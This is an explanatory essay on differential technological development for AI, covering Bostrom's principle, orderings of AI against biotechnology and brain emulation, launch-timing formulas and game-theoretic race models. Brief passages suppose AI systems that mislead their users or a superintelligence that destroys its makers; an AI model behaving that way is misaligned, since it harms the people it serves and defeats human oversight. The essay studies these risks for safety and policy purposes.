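# Differential technological development applied to AI

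## What does it mean to put safer technologies first?

Differential technological development is the principle of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing those that increase it, so that protection arrives before danger. It concerns the order in which inventions arrive and does not require anyone to stop inventing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2002, with nanotechnology and biological weapons among his main examples, and people who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it.

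The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. European ships reached the Americas in the 1490s with diseases to which the people living there had no immunity, and nobody on either side had a vaccine. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering technology away from disasters, sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. Records of inoculation against smallpox, a forerunner of vaccination, go back to 1549 in China, and the practice may be several centuries older. Had vaccines come first, he argues, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. That is probably too strong, because somebody would also have had to carry the vaccines across the ocean and give them to the people at risk, which conquerors had little reason to do. Still, changing only the order of the two technologies would have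 given millions of people a chance of protection.

### From bans to sequence

In *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity might go extinct or permanently ruin its prospects, Nick Bostrom (2002) arrived at the principle by considering a problem with bans. He argued that it is probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent states with limited surveillance, and when the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, because a few factories that keep making ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage. But with Bostrom's other example, a destructive robot the size of a bacterium that copies itself in the natural environment, a single breach could end humanity.

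He thought people can influence the rate at which technologies develop and potentially their sequence, though he added that how much influence "we" have depends on who "we" are. So he proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while accelerating beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In nanotechnology, this meant having defences in place before many independent powers could acquire offensive capabilities. In biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delaying biological warfare agents for as long as possible.

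The argument rests on the claim that perfect bans are unachievable, which history supports. Sandberg reviewed several centuries of attempts to suppress technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and found none that was completely effective. Imperfect bans can still be useful, however. States have largely kept to the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, for instance. Bostrom's reasoning is strongest where a single violator could cause a catastrophe.

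Bostrom returned to the principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far surpass human minds. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives the principle with "development" where the 2002 definition had "implementation". The change is slight, since the earlier paper also discussed rates of development, but it shifts attention from the people who deploy a technology to the people who fund and carry out the research. Bostrom also replies to fatalists in the book. Even if every important capability will be obtained sooner or later, as long as research continues (he calls this the technology completion conjecture), it still matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". The Effective Altruism Forum primer *Differential technological development* reproduces this passage. Funders and governments can affect the timing, the developer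 and the context.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) extended the principle from existential risks to what it called civilisational devastation, meaning anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom also made explicit that the aim is to slow progress towards risk-increasing technologies relative to progress in protective ones. Ideally the protection comes first. Where it can't, a shorter gap is better than a longer one, because other countermeasures, or luck, may prevent disaster in the meantime. If a defence is far harder to build than the weapon, or if destruction keeps its advantage even once all the technology is mature, then reordering only gains some time.

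The idea came from the literature on catastrophe, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought it to people who study innovation policy. They started from a familiar case, in which governments had promoted low-emission technologies to curb the harm from older ones. They then extended the approach by looking at a whole portfolio of technologies at once and asking how some of them reduce the risks of others. Their claims for the idea became more modest over time. In October 2022 the abstract of *Differential technology development* proposed a "responsible innovation principle". By the revision of December 2023 this had become "one lens" for generating options, which policymakers should then weigh against everything else they care about. The earlier version had suggested delaying risky technologies, and the revision added the option of halting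 them. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), also dropped the old name. The more modest claim seems right, because a technology can reduce one risk and still be a bad idea for other reasons.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink, Sandberg and colleagues divide risk-reducing technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies, and Sandberg explains the division in his chapter.

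A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. For example, carbon capture lets a coal-fired power station keep burning coal but emit less. In AI, the central example is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Engineers could instead try to confine an untrustworthy system, as factories fence off industrial robots, but this rules out many of the most valuable uses, such as self-driving vehicles and open-ended question answering. Sandberg also considers controlling a system's motivations far more feasible than keeping an unruly system confined.

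Defensive technologies reduce the harm from a risky technology without changing the technology itself. Sandberg gives the example of car safety, where seat belts, crumple zones and airbags protect people without changing the basic technology of the car. One could argue that a crumple zone does modify the car, so the line between defensive and safety technologies is not sharp. In AI, Sandberg expected language models to enable new kinds of scam. A filter that catches machine-written scam messages in a victim's inbox is defensive, because it works whether or not the model's developer cooperates.

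A substitute technology serves the same purpose as the risky one at less risk. Solar power can replace fossil fuels, and manufacturers found replacements for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In AI, a hospital might install a narrow program that only reads X-rays instead of a general-purpose agent with access to all the hospital's computers. But a substitute reduces risk only to the extent that people adopt it, and the hospital may have wanted the general agent because it could do other tasks too.

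### The two sides in AI

In AI, the contrast is usually between capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment and interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. Both capability and safety research matter most for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because new abilities and the dangers they bring tend to appear in those models first.

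Sandberg considers the principle's application to AI "very clear", because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone has a method of ensuring its safety. Many alignment researchers therefore want safety methods to advance faster than capabilities. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart because much AI work is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. For example, an interpretability tool that helps engineers learn why a model misleads its users may also help them build a stronger model. Researchers disagree about which projects lower risk on balance.

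The protective side includes more than alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues for preparing for a wider range of challenges. It rejects the view, common among those who expect superintelligent AI, that everything depends on alignment because humanity permanently loses power over its future if alignment fails and can use the aligned AI to solve its other problems if it succeeds. If the paper is right, defences and substitutes deserve attention alongside the training of the models themselves.

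### Speeding up, slowing down and moving everything at once

The principle has two parts, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and a person can accept one without the other. Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies, partly for political reasons. Researchers resist any threat to their funding, while new money for desirable technologies excites people.

He also has a more interesting reason, based on what he and others call the unilateralist's curse. Some actions, such as releasing a new organism, can affect everyone even if only one actor takes them. Suppose that twenty laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Effective delay therefore needs near-unanimity, which gets harder as the number of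 actors grows. The same arithmetic helps beneficial projects. If ten funders each have an independent 80 per cent chance of wrongly turning down a good piece of safety research, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and both are too high for real laboratories and funders, who read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, one funder can start a protective project, whereas one cautious laboratory can't stop a dangerous one. Speeding up protective technology still won't be enough on its own where the dangerous technology is advancing faster.

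Relative timing is also different from overall speed. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fourteen, leaving the world unprotected for four years. If funders bring both forward by five years, the gap stays the same, but if they bring only the defence forward by five years, it disappears. The primer *Differential technological development* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argues that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would make the nineteenth century far more pleasant to live in, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years earlier. On this view, general progress does much less for the distant future than changing which technologies arrive first.

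Overall speed still matters. If all research ran twice as fast, the two technologies in the example would arrive in years five and seven. The gap would shrink to two years, which is an improvement, but legislatures and inspectors working at their old pace would have only half as long to prepare. AI could have a similar effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will drive very rapid technological development. Bostrom points out that if civilisation is slowly getting better at handling dangerous inventions, there is reason to delay the riskiest ones even when no particular defence is expected. In 2002 he treated advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, except those made by "responsible" countries, which he counted as an advantage. Few governments consider themselves irresponsible, so almost any of them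 could claim this exception.

### When the principle can guide action

Putting safer technologies first requires that people can anticipate the risks, that they can change when technologies are developed, and that the technology they bring forward actually reduces the risk. Sandbrink and colleagues name the first two requirements and find that both are "sometimes viable", while Sandberg states the third explicitly.

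Predictions about how a technology will be used can fail badly. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers then translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Bostrom concedes that differential technological development depends on some foresight. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball destroys the civilisation that draws it. He writes that the strategy makes no sense if the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise. It needs clues, such as a texture that hints at a ball's colour.

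Such clues exist for some technologies. Sandberg thinks that dangers are easier to foresee when they follow from a technology's defining feature, as with the energy of nuclear reactions, and when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a systematic map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie.

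Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, but he calls them bad examples because an arms race motivated both and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Smaller sums may have more effect in neglected fields, where the first studies often yield the most knowledge. *Differential technology development* states in its 2022 abstract that the approach can still be useful after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

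A protective technology can also fail because people don't use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that block unauthorised use. Sandberg reports that the military resented the locks and delayed installing them for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features added late often do little, which is a reason to put safety first within a single project too.

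AI fits some of Sandberg's criteria better than others. He favours protective technologies that act directly on the source of a danger, as alignment does. But he expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict, and few technologies are more general than AI. He also thinks research solves a problem most reliably when it improves an existing standardised technical core. He described alignment at the time as "an active field of theory and increasingly practice", which falls short of having such a core.

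## Should advanced AI come before or after biotechnology, nanotechnology and brain emulation?

AI is hard to steer partly because it is so general, but that generality could also make it a defence against other dangers. Bostrom argued in 2002 that superintelligence should therefore arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise governments on policy and speed up nanotechnology research, shortening the dangerous period between the first self-copying robots and adequate defences against them. He expected such a period because a destructive robot seemed considerably easier to build than a worldwide system for stopping one. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first, and that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what".

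Some made-up numbers show how the argument works. Suppose superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance if people face it alone but 1 per cent if a well-behaved superintelligence helps them. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79 per cent, if AI comes first, and 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 per cent, if nanotechnology comes first.

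The weak point of the 2002 argument is its assumption that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If putting AI first means building it with less preparation, its risk might be 30 per cent instead of 20, and the chance of surviving both would fall to 69 per cent. In this example, putting AI first becomes the worse choice once the lack of preparation adds more than about seven percentage points to the risk from AI.

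### State risk, step risk and the value of waiting

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. As the Effective Altruism Forum entry *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from passing through a transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and a longer transition is not necessarily more dangerous. State risks are therefore a reason to hurry towards whatever would end them. Delay reduces a step risk only if people use the time to make the step safer.

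Natural disasters provide almost no reason to hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, or less than about one in 8,700 over a century. Any serious state risk must therefore come from human activity. *State vs. step risk* associates human-made risks with steps and concludes that most existential risk lies in transitions. A government planning for biotechnology has reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because once many laboratories can engineer a deadly virus, the danger continues year after year.

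The trade-off fits in one line of algebra. Let *r* be the yearly state risk, *T* the number of years people spend preparing, and *p*(*T*) the step risk that remains after that preparation. The chance of getting through both is

S(T) = exp(−rT) × (1 − p(T)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait and the second is the chance of surviving the transition. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that S keeps rising as long as

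−p′(T) / (1 − p(T)) > r.

Delaying superintelligence lowers the total risk as long as the yearly fall in step risk, divided by the chance that the transition succeeds, is greater than the yearly state risk. This assumes that a successful superintelligence permanently ends the state risk.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) considers a step risk that falls by a constant proportion *k* each year. The condition for waiting then becomes p > r/(r + k), where *p* is the current step risk and *r* is the annual state risk. If the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the step risk falls by 10 per cent a year, humanity should wait until the step risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. The table applies the same formula to a step risk that starts at 20 per cent. All the inputs are illustrative.

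| State risk per year | Yearly fall in step risk | Step risk at the best launch date | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 3% | 10% | 20% | none | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 72 years | 89% |
| 1% | 2% | 20% | none | 80% |

When safety improves by 10 per cent a year, immediate launch is best if the state risk is above 2.5 per cent. Slower safety progress lengthens the best wait from 30 years to 72 when the world is fairly safe, but removes the reason to wait when the state risk is 1 per cent. Delay also loses its value if safety research stalls or less careful developers take the lead.

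Biotechnology can change *r*, the state risk. If better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks cut it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the best wait in the table grows from 8 years to 30, and the chance of survival rises from 84 per cent to 96. Even someone who worries mainly about AI therefore has reason to want biological defences before superintelligence. But AI short of superintelligence may raise *r*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make new and more lethal biological weapons. Weaker AI could thus bring dangerous biotechnology forward while the AI that might defend against it is still years away, so "AI before biotechnology" is not really a single ordering.

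Binder also points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a step risk of about 9 per cent, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1 per cent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15 per cent to 5 could persuade that government to launch at once. This would do harm if the government would otherwise have waited long enough for somebody more patient to launch first.

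An alternative to choosing which technology comes first is to speed up all of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if danger depends only on the level of technology, moving faster through the dangerous levels lowers the total state risk, or leaves it unchanged if catastrophe was certain anyway. They stress that this holds only if the acceleration is perfectly balanced. In their counterexample, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, which turns a survivable future into a certain catastrophe.

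### Smarter people and faster computers

Some technologies matter here mainly because they change how well people handle the arrival of AI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) thought that the most attractive path to superintelligence might be to enhance human minds first, through genetic engineering and better institutions. He accepted that smarter people would advance computer science faster and so bring superintelligence forward, but he still thought enhancement worthwhile because more competent people would build and oversee the machines. In the formula, enhancement shortens *T* but makes *p* fall faster.

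The obvious difficulty is time, since a child born in 2026 with enhanced genes would probably not start a research career until about 2050. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, have suggested that genetically engineered geniuses could later help humanity through the transition. Their plan is at least consistent, because the ban would provide the decades that enhancement needs. Without a long delay to AI, better institutions are the only part of Bostrom's proposal that could arrive soon enough to help.

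Faster computers look worse, for reasons set out in *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to part of Bostrom's book for an online reading group. Bostrom argues that better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building. If hardware accumulates before anyone finds the right software, the new system can spread across all of it at once, leaving people little time to respond. Cheap hardware also helps small projects, which Bostrom expected to be less careful. A sudden takeoff also makes it more likely that a single authority ends up in charge of the world. Bostrom counts this in favour of faster hardware, though a single authority with bad aims would be very hard to remove.

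Bostrom grants that computers made the internet possible, and with it the community of people who study AI risk, but he thinks existing hardware is probably good enough for such purposes. Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreements the guide summarises, replied that people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines. She is right that the benefits of hardware are hard to foresee, which is a reason for less confidence in Bostrom's conclusion, but this doesn't show that the unforeseen benefits outweigh the dangers he lists.

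### Would brain emulation be a safer route?

Whole brain emulation means making a working digital copy of a particular person's brain. In the method Bostrom describes, technicians would freeze or otherwise preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with microscopes. Software would then trace the connections between neurons, and a powerful computer would run the resulting map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. The method needs very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

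In 2002, brain emulation was the main exception to Bostrom's preferred order. Nanotechnology would make brains much easier to copy, so anyone who thought superintelligence should come from copied humans had a reason to want nanotechnology first. By 2014 Bostrom had become more doubtful, and *Superintelligence 27* covers the arguments.

One attraction of developing brain emulation before AI is that people already have long experience of how humans behave. But that experience would be a poor guide to an emulation that engineers had modified, and engineers could in principle design an AI to be easy to understand. The second objection is weaker now, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks that learn from data, and their developers still can't explain much of what goes on inside them.

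Emulations might also inherit human values. Bostrom doubts the first ones would, because an emulation could do profitable work long before the technology could preserve a person's character. He expects cruder attempts to produce what he calls a "distorted human-ish mind". Even a perfect copy would have human failings, and people with great power have often treated others badly.

Emulations might improve on humans only by being faster and more numerous, in which case the takeoff could be slower than with AI and easier to control. But a slower takeoff also makes it more likely that several powers will compete, which Bostrom considers dangerous. The guide's author doubts that emulation would be slower, because there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress. An emulation with one missing part is presumably of little use, while a complete one can be copied to as many computers as are available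 to run it.

Bostrom's most serious worry is that research on brain emulation would instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any person's mind. Scientists who learn enough about the brain to start copying it may also learn enough to build this kind of AI. He regards this as a bad outcome because developers could get neuromorphic AI to work without fully understanding it.

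Even if brain emulation succeeds, somebody may build superintelligent AI afterwards, so humanity would face two transitions instead of one. The AI transition should be safer than if it had come first. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and the group that led in emulation might have enough of a lead to build AI without rushing.

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20 per cent risk, while emulation carries a 10 per cent risk and cuts the later risk from AI to 5 per cent. The chance of survival is then 80 per cent for going straight to AI and about 86 per cent (0.90 × 0.95) for developing emulation first. But an attempt at emulation might instead lead to neuromorphic AI. If neuromorphic AI carries a 30 per cent risk, and the chance of ending up with it is above roughly 35 per cent, the attempt is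 riskier than going straight to AI. The case for emulation therefore depends heavily on how much can be learned about brains without making AI easier to build.

### The silent sky

Bostrom's preference for careful preparation assumes that state risk is low compared with the step risk from AI. Amodei challenged this assumption with the Great Filter argument. Astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen signs of a civilisation that has spread through space. At least one step from a lifeless planet to such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard. The hard step may be behind us, if life rarely begins. But if it lies ahead, something probably destroys civilisations like ours.

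If something stops civilisations from spreading through the galaxy, it is unlikely to be a superintelligence that kills its makers and then colonises the galaxy itself, because its machines would be as visible to us as its makers would have been. On this view, the danger is more likely to come before AI and to include threats that nobody has thought of. That would raise *r* and favour reaching superintelligence sooner.

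Participants in the reading group replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without leaving its planet. One also thought the known risks look far too small to account for the filter, which suggests the filter is behind us. Another problem with using the argument to justify haste is that if reaching superintelligence quickly were a reliable escape, some earlier civilisation would probably have done it, and its successors should be visible too. The Great Filter is a reason to take unknown dangers seriously, but we can't use it to estimate how large they are per year, which we need to know to decide about delay.

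### The interests of people now alive

The calculations so far consider only whether humanity survives. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and asks what would be best for people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, launching now gives people more expected years of life than never launching whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This comparison leaves out the option of launching later.

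When Bostrom allows for waiting, ordinary death acts like a state risk of 2.5 per cent a year. In his formula, the best time to launch is when step risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), where m₀ is today's death rate of 1/40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and k is the rate at which step risk falls. If step risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is between three and four months. The same step risk gave a best wait of 30 years when only humanity's survival counted and the state risk was 0.1 per cent a year.

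Safety research may not progress evenly, however. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. In his more detailed models, the best option is often to pause for months or a few years at that point, before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

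Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch safe AI, because existing people would lose less from that wait than they would from a ten-year wait today. Life-extending medicine is rarely on lists of protective technologies, but on this view it would make delaying AI much less harmful.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. A critic in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply there defended the person-affecting view as one element of a more complicated ethics, without claiming it was correct. Treating the result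 as one consideration among several seems right. Anyone who gives substantial weight to future generations will accept a much longer wait than Bostrom's models recommend.

### Which orderings are still open in 2026

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has expressed a more basic doubt that people should act on long, abstract arguments about the far future. The examples above partly support him, since modest changes to their invented numbers reverse the preferred order. *Superintelligence 27* raises a similar concern about Bostrom's chapter. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends actions that look good under many assumptions, such as AI safety research and efforts to reduce every source of existential risk. These actions lower *p* or *r* in the formula directly, and people can start on them without first settling the ideal launch date.

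Human brain emulation now looks very unlikely to arrive before advanced AI unless AI development halts for a long time. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating one would require knowing how the connections behave as well as where they run. The worry about neuromorphic AI has changed because developers have already built powerful systems from artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, without emulating one. Detailed brain maps might still help them build better systems.

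The self-copying nanorobots that Bostrom feared in 2002 do not exist yet, so superintelligence could still come before them. The order of AI and biotechnology is a more urgent question because both are advancing now. Vaccines, outbreak detection and treatments for ageing could each come before or after superintelligence. The length of any pause between building a superintelligent system and deploying it is also undecided. Bostrom thinks company leaders and governments may have more control over that pause than over when the system first becomes possible.

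## What do formal models say about a race between safety and capability?

Several companies and governments are developing AI at once, and each may fear that a rival will finish first. The calculations about delay left this out, because they treated humanity as a single decision-maker choosing a launch date. Game theorists and economists have built simple models of this competition, which help show when it makes people careless and whether better safety technology offsets that carelessness.

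### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

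A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. In their simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

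All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is εse/μ. But if the team wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. It wins one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

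se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

If μ/(ne) is greater than 1, where n is the number of teams, the teams choose complete safety, as in the paper. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne). With μ = e = 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

The derivation also explains why races with many teams are dangerous. Skimping on safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams compete, but the added danger matters only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals. A large μ makes a race safer, because differences in skill then mostly decide the winner and skimping on safety helps a team little.

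In this model, better-informed teams take more risk. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take large risks. When μ = e = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses only the safety level that every team would choose if none knew any team's capability, including its own.

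If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only if its safety is more than Δ below the leader's. The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the runner-up. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2.

Secrecy between teams lowers the risk when capability matters a great deal. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 4, the risk is about 8 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 23 per cent if everyone knows everything. When capabilities are private, a winner takes risks only if it is weak, which requires every other team to be weak too. When they are public, a strong team also takes risks if another strong team is close to it. For the same reason, adding teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private and μ is high.

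These comparisons depend on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, varied how decisive a small lead is. In their model, states that learn about their rivals may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. Public information was less risky than private information except in highly decisive races. AI companies know a good deal about one another because they publish test scores for their models, and whether that is dangerous depends on how decisive a small lead is.

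### Cheaper precautions and safer recklessness

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains little. The last is a form of differential technological development. Their model has no term for progress in safety technology, but one is easy to add, and the effect depends on the kind of progress.

If a new technique halves the speed teams lose by taking precautions, the score becomes c − s/2, and the equilibrium is the same as if μ had doubled. With e = 1 and μ originally 1, the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, falls from 80 to 60 per cent for five teams and from 50 per cent to zero for two.

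Now suppose that a technique leaves the speed cost unchanged but makes every AI less dangerous, however careless its developers. Let *q* be the fraction of the original danger that remains, so that an AI works with probability v = 1 − q(1 − s). Cutting safety by ε now brings an expected gain of εve/μ and an expected loss of εq/n. In equilibrium,

v = qμ/(ne).

A smaller *q* therefore lowers the chance of success, as long as the teams still have precautions to drop. With two teams and μ = e = 1, a technique that removes a third of the danger raises the risk from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. Each precaution now prevents less harm, and winning is worth more because the winner's AI is more likely to work, so both teams drop all precautions. After that, further improvements lower the risk, but a technique must remove more than half of the original danger to bring the risk below the initial 50 per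 cent.

In this model, making precautions easier to take is clearly better than making carelessness less deadly. For example, an automated test that takes an hour instead of a month makes precautions easier, while an emergency shutdown system might only make carelessness less deadly if developers respond to it by testing less.

### Is AI development a race of this kind?

Competition is dangerous in this model because the winner takes everything. That assumption only partly fits AI in 2026, since several companies sell frontier models and a company that falls behind can release a better one later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that a country could completely dominate the others by being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They did not think a race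 to AGI was under way when they wrote.

But teams act on what they believe, and a false belief that the winner takes everything would produce the same carelessness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the United States government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. They describe the thinking behind such plans as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. They reply that racing also raises many risks for whoever races, including the likely winner, and makes the rival more likely to race. A government that takes this into account may do better by offering cooperation.

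The model may also understate the danger from AI. In the model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, so the other teams' precautions don't matter. Real companies that don't finish first still release their systems, and any of those systems could do harm.

### When safety improvements backfire

Extra risk-taking that offsets safety gains is called risk compensation. It is central to the more detailed model of two rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). Unlike the teams in the earlier model, these states can wait until they understand the technology better.

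Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to wait or deploy a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The strongest version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, while a weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1. Because *e* is below 1, each state would rather lose than cause a disaster.

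Stafford and colleagues' main example has a leader at level 2, a laggard at level 1 and an enmity of 0.3. A state that deploys a version one level below its knowledge runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster, and each state has a 25 per cent chance of learning more in each period. The risk from deploying the strongest available version varies. The table shows how the states behave and the overall risk, which is calculated from the paper's settings. Where several equilibria are possible, the table uses the one with the lowest risk, as the paper does.

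| Risk each time a state deploys its strongest version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version, and both deploy their strongest if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their strongest version at once | 17% |
| 10% | Both deploy their strongest version at once | 11% |

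Here, research that cuts the risk of the strongest version from 25 per cent to 16 makes a disaster about four times as likely, because the states avoid that version when it is very dangerous but rush to use it once it is only fairly dangerous. They change their behaviour when the risk falls to about 20 per cent, and again at about 17. Below 17 per cent they are as reckless as they can be, so any further cut in that risk lowers the overall risk.

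Enmity between rivals either worsens the outcome or leaves it unchanged. But it makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already using their most dangerous technology and have less room to respond by taking more risk. When rivals are less hostile, a safety advance must be larger to do more good than harm.

Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from fielding them, partly out of fear that an unsupervised machine might kill civilians or escalate a crisis. A partial improvement in reliability could persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough to deploy even though substantial danger remains. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can cut the risk substantially, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

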